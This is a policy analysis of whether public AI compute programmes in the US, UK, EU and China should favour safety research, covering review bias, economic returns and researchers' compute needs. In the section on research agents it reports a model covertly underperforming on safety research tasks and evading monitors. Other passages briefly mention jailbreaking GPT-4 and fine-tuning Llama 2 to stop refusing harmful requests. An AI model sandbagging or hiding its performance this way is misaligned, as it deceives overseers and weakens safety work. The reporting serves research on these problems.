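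Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how reviewers respond to new ideas. They ran a grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, hiding applicants' and reviewers' names from each other. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, although a little novelty helped. The team could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

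Unexpectedly, given the objection, reviewers in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. If the same holds in AI, a safety proposal might get higher scores from a chemist than from another safety researcher, and a panel full of safety specialists could put safety applicants at a disadvantage.

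However, scoring a proposal is different from deciding which field deserves more. *Peer review in context* criticizes bias in how scientists judge their own area against others, and a panel that covers every subject has to make the same comparison.

Other research supports the worry about novelty. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites work on a Swiss funding programme in which scientists with novel research records received lower ratings and fewer awards. It attributes such results partly to reviewers who focus on feasibility and possible pitfalls, and finds the problem worse for lower-status scholars. NAIRR's reviewers also judge feasibility, so they may well underrate novel proposals too. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (2009) mentions evidence that interdisciplinary proposals get lower grades, which could hurt safety projects that combine computer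 science with psychology or law.

The same work does note that a number of studies found peer review to work quite well. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial* (2022) reports that higher review scores were associated with slightly more research output for grants from Hungary and the US National Institutes of Health. It also reports that European grants were most likely to go to previous winners at prestigious institutions. Slightly more output is weak support for merit review, particularly because the number of papers is a poor measure of whether the work mattered.

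The remedy for bias in scientific review depends on its cause. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) sets out three possible causes: favouritism towards associates, subjective criteria, and loyalty to schools of thought. Hiding names may reduce favouritism, but when Boudreau and colleagues hid them, novel work still received lower scores.

Defenders of merit review reply that officials can fix its flaws without favouring a topic. They can recruit reviewers from young fields, compare proposals within a field before comparing across fields, make small starter awards without a panel, and draw lots among the good applications. These changes would help every young field, not only safety. Safety may not be the young field that most needs help, since its advocates include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI. All the evidence above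 also comes from grant competitions. Reviews for compute are often lighter, and the Task Force wanted staff to approve the smallest requests in under two weeks, which would reduce the influence of panel members' prejudices.

That reply is convincing about bias, but it doesn't address the comparison between fields. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment is likely to work, but they have no common scale for weighing a test for deceptive AI against a better monsoon forecast. Without guidance from officials, the answer will depend on who is on the panel. The obvious solution is to divide the computing hours among broad fields first and let merit decide within each. Safety would then get a share like any other field, and officials would have to decide how large.

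## The view that public compute should build national industry and models

A government that bought chips to raise economic growth would give companies a large share of the computing time and judge the investment by the products, jobs and tax revenue that followed. It would welcome commercial-style training, which people worried about AI risk would rather keep off public machines. Safety research would get computing time if it helped the national economy or if someone made a separate case for it.

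The growth argument starts from AI's expected effect on productivity. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund staff, uses a model in which AI makes the UK economy 1.4% more productive after ten years. It adds that published estimates for advanced economies range from below 1% to 35% over a decade, so nobody should rely heavily on any one of them.

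Bellon and colleagues expect most of the gain to come from firms that use AI, which weakens the case for using public machines to train national models. An accountancy firm in Leeds gets much the same help from an American model as from a British one, provided it can buy both. When Bellon and colleagues compared countries, skills explained more of the difference in how many firms use AI than computing infrastructure did. They advise the UK to give more priority to clearer regulation and specialist skills.

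The argument for helping start-ups, which Cary made for NAIRR, is narrower and easier to defend. A few thousand free GPU hours could be enough for a new company to build the prototype that investors want to see.

### Insurance against losing foreign models

A few foreign companies build the most capable models, and a government may worry that these companies or their home governments will cut off access or raise the price. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gives "competitiveness and sovereignty" as an aim of the AI gigafactories, planned European sites with up to 100,000 AI chips each.

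Bellon and colleagues treat this as an insurance problem. While foreign models are cheap and good, no single firm has a reason to pay for a domestic alternative that loses money, though all of them would wish somebody had if access failed. The state can cover the cost on everyone's behalf, as it does with flood defences. In their model, even modest domestic investment recovers a substantial share of the output that a disruption would destroy, and the insurance is worth significantly more than the roughly £2 billion the UK government has committed. They also call the danger of losing access more speculative than the skills shortage, because UK firms could still buy access on broadly competitive terms at the time of writing.

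They want the UK to have the chips, electricity, data and trading partners to expand quickly if it needs to, but don't recommend copying the leading models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* similarly says the country needs enough infrastructure to deploy AI "when and where it matters", but needn't build everything.

If a country buys a supercomputer as insurance, it matters less who uses it before an emergency. Biologists, start-ups and interpretability researchers could all share it, and officials could reclaim their computing time in a crisis, as the terms of the UK's open access call already allow. Some users should probably be training large models, since a country that had never trained one would be slow to start. Otherwise, the insurance argument is a reason to buy the machine but not to give any group priority.

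The insurance is also incomplete. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that some forms of public compute don't reduce dependence further up the supply chain. The German supercomputer Jupiter contains 24,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. Those chips would keep working after an export ban, but Germany couldn't easily buy more.

### Six pounds for every pound

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes a government-commissioned report whose central estimate is that the UK's AI compute investments return £6 to the economy for every £1 of public money. The science department hired the consultancy London Economics for £214,422.50 to develop a framework for quantifying such benefits, according to an award notice on the government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2025), and that contract probably led to the estimate.

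Analysts get a ratio like this by valuing each benefit in pounds, adding up the values and dividing by the cost. The ratio depends heavily on which benefits they include. London Economics had already done this for ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer for general science. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2026) considers the science the machine made possible, the skills of the people around it, its economic effects and what UK science would lose without a machine of that class. It puts the benefits at more than £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding.

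If the AI estimate uses similar categories, safety research counts mainly as ordinary research and training. An AI accident that never happened can't be observed and has no market price, and Salmon gives no separate figure for safety. So the ratio is some evidence that public compute can pay for itself without a safety priority, but it can't show whether one would improve or worsen the programme.

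The average return is also a poor guide to the value of helping industry, because it covers everyone who used the machines. In AIRR's first phase the heaviest users were universities, 43 of which ran 414 projects, so academic science may account for much of the return. ARCHER2's higher ratio might suggest that general science is the better investment, though a difference in method could easily explain the gap.

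The return also depends on how much of the work would have happened anyway. Suppose the £6 for each £1 included every benefit from every project, even those whose owners would otherwise have rented chips. If half the benefits would have arrived regardless, the government's money produced £3 for each £1. If five-sixths would have, it only broke even. A careful analyst would subtract some of these benefits before publishing, and the amount subtracted can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

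A department that commissions a study of its own spending has an obvious interest in a high number, and companies have interests too. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK AI minister admitted the £400 billion growth figure came from work commissioned by Google, which sells AI and cloud computing. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, less than a third as much.

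None of this makes the six-to-one estimate wrong. Even if it is optimistic, it would have to be six times too high before the programme lost money. But it would be a mistake to use the estimate as evidence for giving compute hours to companies in particular.

### Who gets onto Europe's AI Factories

The EU has written its preference for small firms into law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29* sets out the amendment that created the AI Factories and took effect in July 2024. Their supercomputers are primarily for developing and testing large general-purpose models and new AI applications, and for scientific problems that need large-scale AI. The governing board's rules must include "dedicated access" for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

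Under the same article, only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that fit the EU's values are eligible. Like the conditions the NAIRR Task Force proposed, this rule gives safety research no advantage over other work.

Companies apply through one of three routes, depending on how much compute they need. The smallest is Playground, which EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes as first come, first served, with "no competitive selection process". Staff check that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically suitable, and can grant access within two working days, for up to three months on one machine. Fast Lane is also first come, first served, and covers awards up to 50,000 GPU hours. Larger awards go through Large Scale, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits to one year. A panel of experts selects from the Large Scale applications,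 which have two deadlines a month.

Small firms therefore benefit mostly from free hours, quick decisions and an access route that academics can't use. They aren't guaranteed a minimum amount of computing time, because the 30% of European time for industrial innovation is a maximum.

The EuroHPC JU rules give some applicants priority because they have already won EU funding. Winners of certain awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, skip further evaluation and go first. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment on the separate route for science. This priority depends on the grant and not the research topic, so a cancer researcher with an EU grant would go ahead of an interpretability team without one. Anyone who wants Europe to favour safety research might get further by changing what the grants pay for than by rewriting the access rules.

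The rules for larger machines also favour start-ups. The Council of the EU's regulation lets member states lend the joint undertaking some of their time on AI Factories and gigafactories, and the relevant recital says this time should go primarily to start-ups and SMEs.

### A national champion on state machines

China has also used state computers to support a much larger company, Huawei. Nagar and Eaves report that Huawei trained some of its Pangu AI models on supercomputers at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-run institution in Shenzhen. Huawei and the laboratory also lead a grid that links AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers, so Huawei helps run the kind of infrastructure its models use.

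The grid belongs to a national computing network that China launched in 2021. A related programme designates eight computing hubs and builds data centres for them in the west, where clean energy is cheaper. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 further centres with clusters of AI chips. Researchers can pay to use the network much as they would for water or electricity, and official documents also name companies as intended users.

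China's dependence on foreign suppliers is already a problem because American export controls limit which chips it can buy. Its officials therefore have a stronger sovereignty argument than Britain's. But favouring a firm of Huawei's size does little for start-ups that can't afford cloud computing, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists "simply subsidising incumbent companies" among the risks of public compute. The UK has a less ambitious plan, a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit that gives start-ups investment and public compute.

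### What outsiders can learn from an open model

Training a national model can also help people who want to understand AI, if the developers publish enough. For example, Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the Alps supercomputer and released its final parameters, the means to reconstruct its training data, and versions saved during training.

Interpretability researchers need a model's final parameters. If they also have the versions saved during training and the training data, they can study how the model came to work as it does.

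Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gives confident but false medical advice. They put the same medical questions to 50 versions saved during training and find that the false answers start between the 20th and the 21st. The training data from that interval includes a large batch of text from a forum about miracle cures. To check whether this text caused the false answers, they train two small models, one with it and one without, and compare them. Without access to the training data, the researcher could find when the answers changed but would have to guess why, and with a closed model they couldn't even find when.

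Such a release lets one very large award support many small studies by people who never applied for time on the large machine. A month of the whole Alps machine comes to about 7.7 million GPU hours, nearly as much as the UK's entire open access call, and few interpretability teams could hope for that much. But running a saved version of the model needs only a handful of chips. The release is also a public good in Nagar and Eaves's sense, which most start-ups' products are not.

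Lemke and Schneider mention another example, TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters that was trained on the public machines LUMI and Jupiter. They think European public machines suit medium-sized models like these. This limits what outsiders can learn from studying the models, because a medium-sized model may lack some of the behaviour that worries people in the most capable systems. Open release also carries risks, since anyone can modify the model, including to remove its safeguards.

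Europe could ask for more openness than it does. EuroHPC JU's general guidance requires AI Factory users to acknowledge the compute in related publications, contribute to events and submit a final report. A start-up could do all of that and keep its model secret. A government could keep these light duties for small awards and require full release for awards of a million GPU hours or more. Some companies would refuse and rent chips instead, but the public would lose little.

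### Would the training happen anyway?

Subsidised compute adds something only if the user would otherwise have done less, or done it much later. Britain already has a lot of private money available. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists pledges that, together with public money, came to over £4 billion in one week in 2026. The chip maker AMD promised up to £2 billion over five years, and the cloud company Nebius roughly £1.7 billion. Bristol runs Isambard-AI and so benefits from enthusiasm about AI investment, and the pledged money may not all be spent, but the pledges make it harder to argue that a shortage of capital is the main obstacle.

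Most British users of advanced compute do not rely on the national machines. Salmon cites an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that national programmes meet around 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. Technopolis drew partly on a survey that probably over-represented people who already use national facilities. Industry relies heavily on commercial clouds.

Nagar and Eaves think early-stage start-ups in the United States may be able to rely on private finance. Europe has less private finance, so a subsidy there should change more start-ups' decisions, but Lemke and Schneider doubt that the AI Factories will change many. Customers of commercial clouds can buy more chips at any moment, which users of the public machines can't do. Only three of the first 13 factories offer access to networks of funders, and only one pays for proofs of concept. Lemke and Schneider expect commercial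 use to stay mostly with prototypes and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a little extra training).

London Economics' evaluation of AIRR is more encouraging. According to Salmon, around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But these are users' own accounts, and people given free compute time may overstate its benefits. The answers also don't show what the same users would have done without AIRR.

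AIRR's partial lottery could provide a much better test, because the winners and losers of a random draw within one tier should be alike on average. Europe's first-come, first-served routes don't allow this comparison. Two years after an AIRR draw, officials could ask the losing companies whether they rented chips, started late or gave up. If most rented chips, the subsidy mainly saved the winners money.

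Until someone does this, the best guess is that free compute adds most for a first prototype, and for models that few customers would pay for, such as those in languages with few speakers. It probably adds least for a start-up that has already raised millions. But officials who want to show results have a reason to pick these start-ups, because they are the most likely to succeed with or without help.

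### Other groups that want to go first

Safety researchers are competing with several other groups for priority access. Public First's *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai* recommends that the UK give open-source AI developers preferential access to compute, using machines such as AIRR. Public First calls its findings independent, but Meta commissioned the study, built its Llama models for others to download and adapt, and would like more British firms to use such models.

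The study's main estimate is that faster adoption of open-source AI would add £40 billion of growth by 2035. It estimates that the compute proposal alone would be worth £50 million or more, roughly an 800th of that, partly from demand for data centres. Public First also expects a return of over 20 to 1 from a tax credit for open-source developers. If every commissioned ratio were right, the government would do better to close AIRR and spend the money on the tax credit.

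The European Parliament wanted reserved compute and "scheduling priority" in the gigafactories for EU-funded research, small companies and organisations that practise open science. These groups make up a large part of the likely demand. Priority helps only while most applicants don't have it. If three-quarters of them qualify, they mostly compete with each other while the remaining quarter waits.

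All these groups say, often rightly, that their work will benefit other people. Advocates of safety research say the same, so they need another reason to get priority. They can point to the size of the danger or the need for scrutiny from outside the companies, neither of which helps a start-up's application much. Open-source developers can answer that outside scrutiny depends on having models whose internals outsiders can inspect, and Apertus supports this point. A government that accepted both arguments might give priority to research that examines models and to training runs whose results anyone can examine, but not to ordinary commercial-style training.

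## Is compute what independent safety research lacks?

Safety researchers have a stronger claim to priority access if a shortage of chips is holding them back. Priority does little for researchers who already have enough chips or mainly need a company's permission to examine its model. The companies that build the most capable models have their own chips, so the question is about independent researchers, mostly in universities and nonprofits. Their needs depend heavily on the kind of work they do.

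### What each kind of research uses

Testing a closed model through a paid interface can cost very little. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably used less than $100 of compute. They assumed 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and replies of the same length, for which OpenAI would have charged about $24. Some tests cost far more, because a model that works on a programming task for hours reads and writes a lot of text. At GPT-3's old price, 1,000 tasks of a million tokens each would cost $60,000. In both cases the model runs on the company's own chips, so the researcher needs money to pay the company rather than time on a public supercomputer.

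The cost of interpretability research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, varies much more. Many teams use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each pattern will mean something to a person. For example, one might be active mainly when the model reads a fraudulent email. In the experiments for *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training a sparse autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. Most university departments could provide that much computing time.

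Training a full set of autoencoders for a large model is much harder. Language models have dozens of layers, and a researcher tracing a piece of reasoning from start to finish may need autoencoders for all of them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 for Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models, using over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), required about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

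The first Gemma Scope looks less daunting when measured in GPU hours. It took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which was roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An H100 running at half its top speed would do that fifth in around 40,000 hours, or four of AIRR's entry-level awards. Storage might be the bigger obstacle. Activity from a single point in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, and the chips had to read it back at more than a gibibyte a second. A programme that awards GPU hours without fast disks might not be enough for such a project.

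If one team trains a sparse autoencoder and publishes it, other researchers can use it without training their own. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others had already released, using at most 150,000 samples of internal activity in each test. Independent researchers who rely on released autoencoders depend on what companies choose to publish. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope team has made fundamental research on these tools a lower priority, according to the company's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

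Other researchers train a flaw into a model to see whether a test can detect it or a remedy can remove it. They can keep the cost down by starting from a finished open model and training it a little more. The Center for AI Safety's *compute cluster* page describes one team that spent a few hundred dollars training Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

Training models from scratch to study how a behaviour develops takes more compute. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated training times by timing a few steps and multiplying up. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had used 64 GPUs for three days. The paper estimated that, with better software settings, four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU hours. Training twenty versions that differed in one respect would then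 take about 35,000 GPU hours. Training the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, just once would take eight A100s 77 days.

Theoretical research needs hardly any compute. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method produces honest models gains almost nothing from priority access.

### Evidence of a shortage

The best-known studies of academic compute date from 2024. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

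Universities have lost ground in building large models, but their safety research hasn't necessarily stalled. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute this loss to a shortage of engineers as well as money, and they note that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. Academics also began studying models that companies had released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on models of that family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

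Besiroglu and colleagues worry that outsiders will scrutinise the largest models less, and they want public compute to support interpretability, safety and security. They also want it to support open models for neglected tropical diseases and exploratory research that might fail, so their proposal is closer to giving priority to whatever companies neglect than to safety specifically.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to three days for a chip. The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people annoyed about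 compute may have been more likely to answer.

Later work makes the shortage look less general. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that other systems build on. The median paper used four GPUs. Papers on the first, most expensive stage of training used significantly more, but other differences between kinds of research were not significant. Papers on security, one of the subjects closest to safety, if anything used slightly fewer. Only about one paper in six gave its number of GPUs, and these figures are probably too low, since 46% of the papers that Hao and colleagues could check with the first author had used more than they reported.

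Having more chips also only weakly predicts which research becomes influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the papers that gave enough detail, the best-equipped fifth had 84–90% of the GPU power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for year, topic and other differences, papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher by citations. Most highly cited papers came from outside the best-equipped fifth.

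This is decent evidence against the idea that good AI research always needs a large cluster. But Chen and colleagues could study only finished papers, so their data would miss an experiment that a researcher gave up on because it needed 500 chips. Citations are also a poor measure of safety work, since a careful check that finds nothing wrong with a model may attract few.

The closest evidence on research into how models work comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure problems kept researchers from using them. They had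 built a service to solve those problems, which gave them a reason to favor this explanation, and some researchers prefer small models because they are easier to understand. Still, results from weak models may not hold for the models people use, which makes this gap more worrying than the general one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to compute a main driver of the divide in AI research. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 survey on a larger scale. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still used a 2024 survey as their source for the four GPUs and the missing cloud budgets. A funder who wants to know how many safety projects fail for lack of chips in 2026 would have to collect the data.

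### How much NAIRR can supply

In 2024 CSET added up the computing power of the chips in the NAIRR pilot's first six facilities and got 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as much as 5,000 H100s. Other scientists were already using most of these machines, so CSET also counted the time that NAIRR projects received, which was about 3.3 million hours. Leaving out 750,000 hours that weren't tied to a particular machine, CSET calculated that the projects could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

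GPT-4 came out in 2023, and companies rarely disclose how much compute their newer models took. The size of their machines gives some idea. If xAI ran all 200,000 chips in Colossus at full speed, and each chip matched an H100, they would use as much compute as CSET's total for NAIRR in about six hours and more than 350 times as much in three months.

CSET's estimate is itself out of date, because the Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024.

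NAIRR is therefore far too small to train a leading model, but few of the projects above require that. Running at half speed would halve the 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would still cover about 25 projects the size of the first Gemma Scope. The comparison with a frontier training run matters more if the goal is for NAIRR to compete with companies than if the goal is to help outsiders study what companies have built.

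### Two facilities built for this work

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers examine large open models without having chips of their own. It runs on machines at NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports that the NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to create NDIF.

On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves some chips, loads a model onto them and runs it alone. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of chip memory, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so the researcher also has to split it across several servers. NDIF instead keeps the model loaded so that several people can share one copy, which spreads the cost. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop, perhaps to switch on three neurons and see whether the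 model completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". NDIF's software, NNsight, converts the program into steps and sends them to the supercomputer, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked for.

NDIF's *The Fabric* advertises free access. One of the machines NDIF uses, DeltaAI, has 608 chips of about the H100's class, according to NCSA, but NDIF shares them with other scientists. NDIF also uses NAIRR resources, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. It lists 32 papers that used its service. NDIF shows that a government can support interpretability research with a targeted grant for software and staff, on machines that serve every field, without giving that research priority across a whole programme.

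The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster solely for machine learning safety research. It originally had 256 A100s, but its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* now lists 80. Running constantly, 80 chips provide about 700,000 GPU hours a year. Isambard-AI, which has newer chips, can supply that many in less than six days, so reserving 1.5% of its time for safety research would more than match the cluster.

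The Center for AI Safety currently accepts new outside applications to its compute cluster only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The general form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed and states that limited capacity had already restricted the cluster primarily to professors. According to the *New Project Approval Form*, jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff approve a longer run, and jobs that need many GPUs have lower priority. These restrictions suggest that safety researchers want more chips than the cluster has. Demand for free compute often exceeds supply, though AIRR's early capacity was enough to meet demand.

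The cluster's users have published dozens of papers, including an automatic method for getting round GPT-4's safeguards and a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions. But we can't tell from a list of papers what would have happened without the cluster. Many of the users are professors at universities like Berkeley, Stanford and Cambridge, and some would have found other chips, tried a smaller experiment or finished a few months later. NDIF's count has the same weakness, and it may also include people who used NNsight on their own machines.

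A fairer test would compare researchers who got access to the cluster with similar researchers who applied when it was full. If the second group published nearly as much, on models just as large, a shortage of chips wasn't limiting their work. The fall from 256 chips to 80 allows a second test, because users who lost capacity must have either replaced it or dropped some experiments.

### Access to models, staff and money

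Some people think independent researchers lack models to study more than they lack chips. NDIF can load only models whose parameters its staff can obtain, which rules out the leading closed ones. Heim and Anderljung anticipated this problem in 2022 and proposed that NAIRR build a platform for studying both models it hosted itself and closed models hosted by their developers. Researchers could run interpretability experiments and train the models further, which ordinary commercial interfaces often don't allow, while developers kept control of the parameters of their closed models.

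They expected persuading companies to be the hardest part. Their suggestions included paying developers, promising strong cybersecurity, and creating an expectation that models trained on NAIRR would be available through the platform. The last gives a public programme some leverage over its own users, but none over a company with 200,000 chips.

In autumn 2026 two leading companies went further than Heim and Anderljung had asked, though only for a few organisations. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports they write. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within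 an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside a company may be able to examine a model before its release or read records of how staff use it. No public supercomputer can supply that access, and a million GPU hours at Bristol would not replace it. But the companies chose which evaluators to admit, and a professor who wants to check METR's findings still has to work from outside. Compute remains important for that professor and for anyone studying open models.

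Staff may also be scarcer than chips. Large clusters need specialists to run them, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that university research in machine learning often comes from individuals or small teams. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the right software settings cut the time to train Pythia-1B on four A100s from 41 days to 18, so in that case a good engineer saved more time than doubling the number of chips would have.

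In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of renting eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per chip per hour. At that rate, running four chips day and night for 123 days would cost about $22,000. Four people paid $6,000 a month would cost about $97,000 over the same period if they worked full-time. By this rough calculation, people cost more than compute unless they spend less than about a quarter of their time on the project. Compute would be a much larger share of the cost of a project like Gemma Scope.

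Allen and Taufer add that applying for resources also takes time. Researchers with heavy teaching loads and little administrative help have to write the proposals, prepare the budgets and handle the reporting themselves. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Free compute tends to go to people who already have the support to use it, and a safety priority by itself would probably favour the same universities.

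A funder could give safety researchers cash and let them choose between engineers, rented chips and access to closed models. Cash would suit anyone who tests closed models, and it avoids awarding GPU hours to people who can't use them. Public machines are better for large projects on open models, because buying chips in bulk is cheaper than renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that owning eight A100s costs under $200,000, less than a third of the five-year rental price, though this excludes the cost of staff to run them.

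### When AI agents do the research

If AI agents can do research, compute can partly make up for the shortage of safety researchers. A compute grant would then cover designing experiments, writing the code and checking the results, as well as running them. A small field with few experienced researchers might gain more from this than a large one.

Agents have already found things that experts missed. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, roughly what the four hypothetical researchers above would cost. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human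 AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A supercomputer ordered now might not start running until after that.

Safety research may be harder to hand over to AI agents than cryptography. An expert can check whether an attack on a signature method works, but it is much harder to tell whether a new test for deception would catch a model that was good at deceiving. The agents may also do this work badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research on improving capabilities. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model showed essentially no such gap, so the problem may be fixable.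 But a university that gave thousands of GPU hours to agents like this would need people to check their work closely.

Automation also strengthens the case for compute in every other field. Biologists, for example, can use research agents and check many of the results in a laboratory. Safety would deserve a larger share of compute hours only if agents raised the value of safety research more than that of research in other fields, and nobody has shown that yet.

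Public machines also can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra without the companies' parameters, so researchers would have to use open models as agents or pay for the closed ones. For a team that wants the strongest agents, money to buy access would be more useful than priority on a public supercomputer. Reserved chips would help more with the experiments those agents design, such as training twenty versions of a small model to see which one learns to deceive.

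## Can safety research be defined well enough to be favoured?

A team that trains twenty small models to see which learn to deceive is clearly doing safety research. Many applications are harder to classify, such as a project to stop a chatbot from inventing facts. Once safety projects get extra GPU hours, applicants also have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

Officials therefore need a test that two reviewers could apply separately to the same short proposal and usually agree on. How much disagreement officials can tolerate depends on the kind of priority. In a thematic call, a reviewer who misjudges a project's topic can still reject it for weak methods. Under ranking priority, the mistake matters only when the machine is full. Under a set-aside, a mislabelled project uses hours meant for safety research, and officials can still report they met the target.

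### Three official lists

The NAIRR Pilot's first call listed five research aims. The 2025 version of the CREATE AI Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress (*H.R. 2385*), lists topics that officials would have to favour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives examples of its research areas.

| Topic | First NAIRR call | CREATE AI Act | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
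| Testing AI systems | Named | Only through "safety" | Part of most of its areas |
| Accuracy and reliability | Named | Perhaps through "trustworthiness" | Only where systems don't behave as intended |
| Interpretability | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Privacy | Named | Named | Not named |
| Ethics and bias | Named | Ethics named | Not named |
| Resistance to attack | Named | Through "security" | Named, as safeguards against misuse |
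| Alignment with human aims | Named | Only through "safety" | Named, along with control of misaligned systems |
| AI's help with cyberattacks | Not named | Through "security" or "risk mitigation" | Named |
| Influence on people and society | Not named | Through "public interest" | Named |

The lists all include whether AI systems are safe, resist attack and do what people intend. They differ on whether to include accuracy, privacy and social effects, which cover a great many applications. The NAIRR list fits the argument from neglect least well, because it includes accuracy, which every AI company already works on.

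The bill's bigger problem is that its list of priority topics is too broad. Officials would have to give a "significant percentage" of NAIRR's compute each year to projects whose primary focus is related to the listed topics, and consider those projects first when demand exceeds supply. But the list ends with "other topics that demonstrate that a project is in the public interest". A cancer study would qualify, so officials could meet the requirement without supporting any safety research.

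AISI doesn't need its list to sort outside applicants, because its own staff choose the experiments. A dedicated track is for a named organisation, which avoids having to define a topic, but this works only as long as the organisation keeps to its purpose.

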